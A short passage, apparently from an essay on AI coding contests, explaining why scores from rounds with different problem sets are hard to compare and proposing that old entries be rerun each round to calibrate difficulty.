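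The main objection to this kind of contest is that results from different rounds are hard to compare. Suppose each round has 100 new problems, equally difficult on average. An unchanged program that solves 7.5% of such problems on average could score 4% in one round and 11% in the next, because the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 3.7 points. If one round draws on simpler software projects, scores will also rise without any progress in AI. ARC Prize has a similar problem because it replaces its test about once a year.

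Organisers could reduce the problem by running some old entries again in every round. Suppose the first winner's program scored 7.5% originally and 12% on a later set, where the new winner scored 15%. The later problems were probably easier, and the new program's real lead would be nearer 3 points than 7.5. With only 100 problems per round, organisers would need several old programs to estimate the difference in difficulty well. Kaggle entries suit this because the organisers can keep the programs, as NIST does. With commercial models, the comparison works only while the company keeps the old version available and unchanged.
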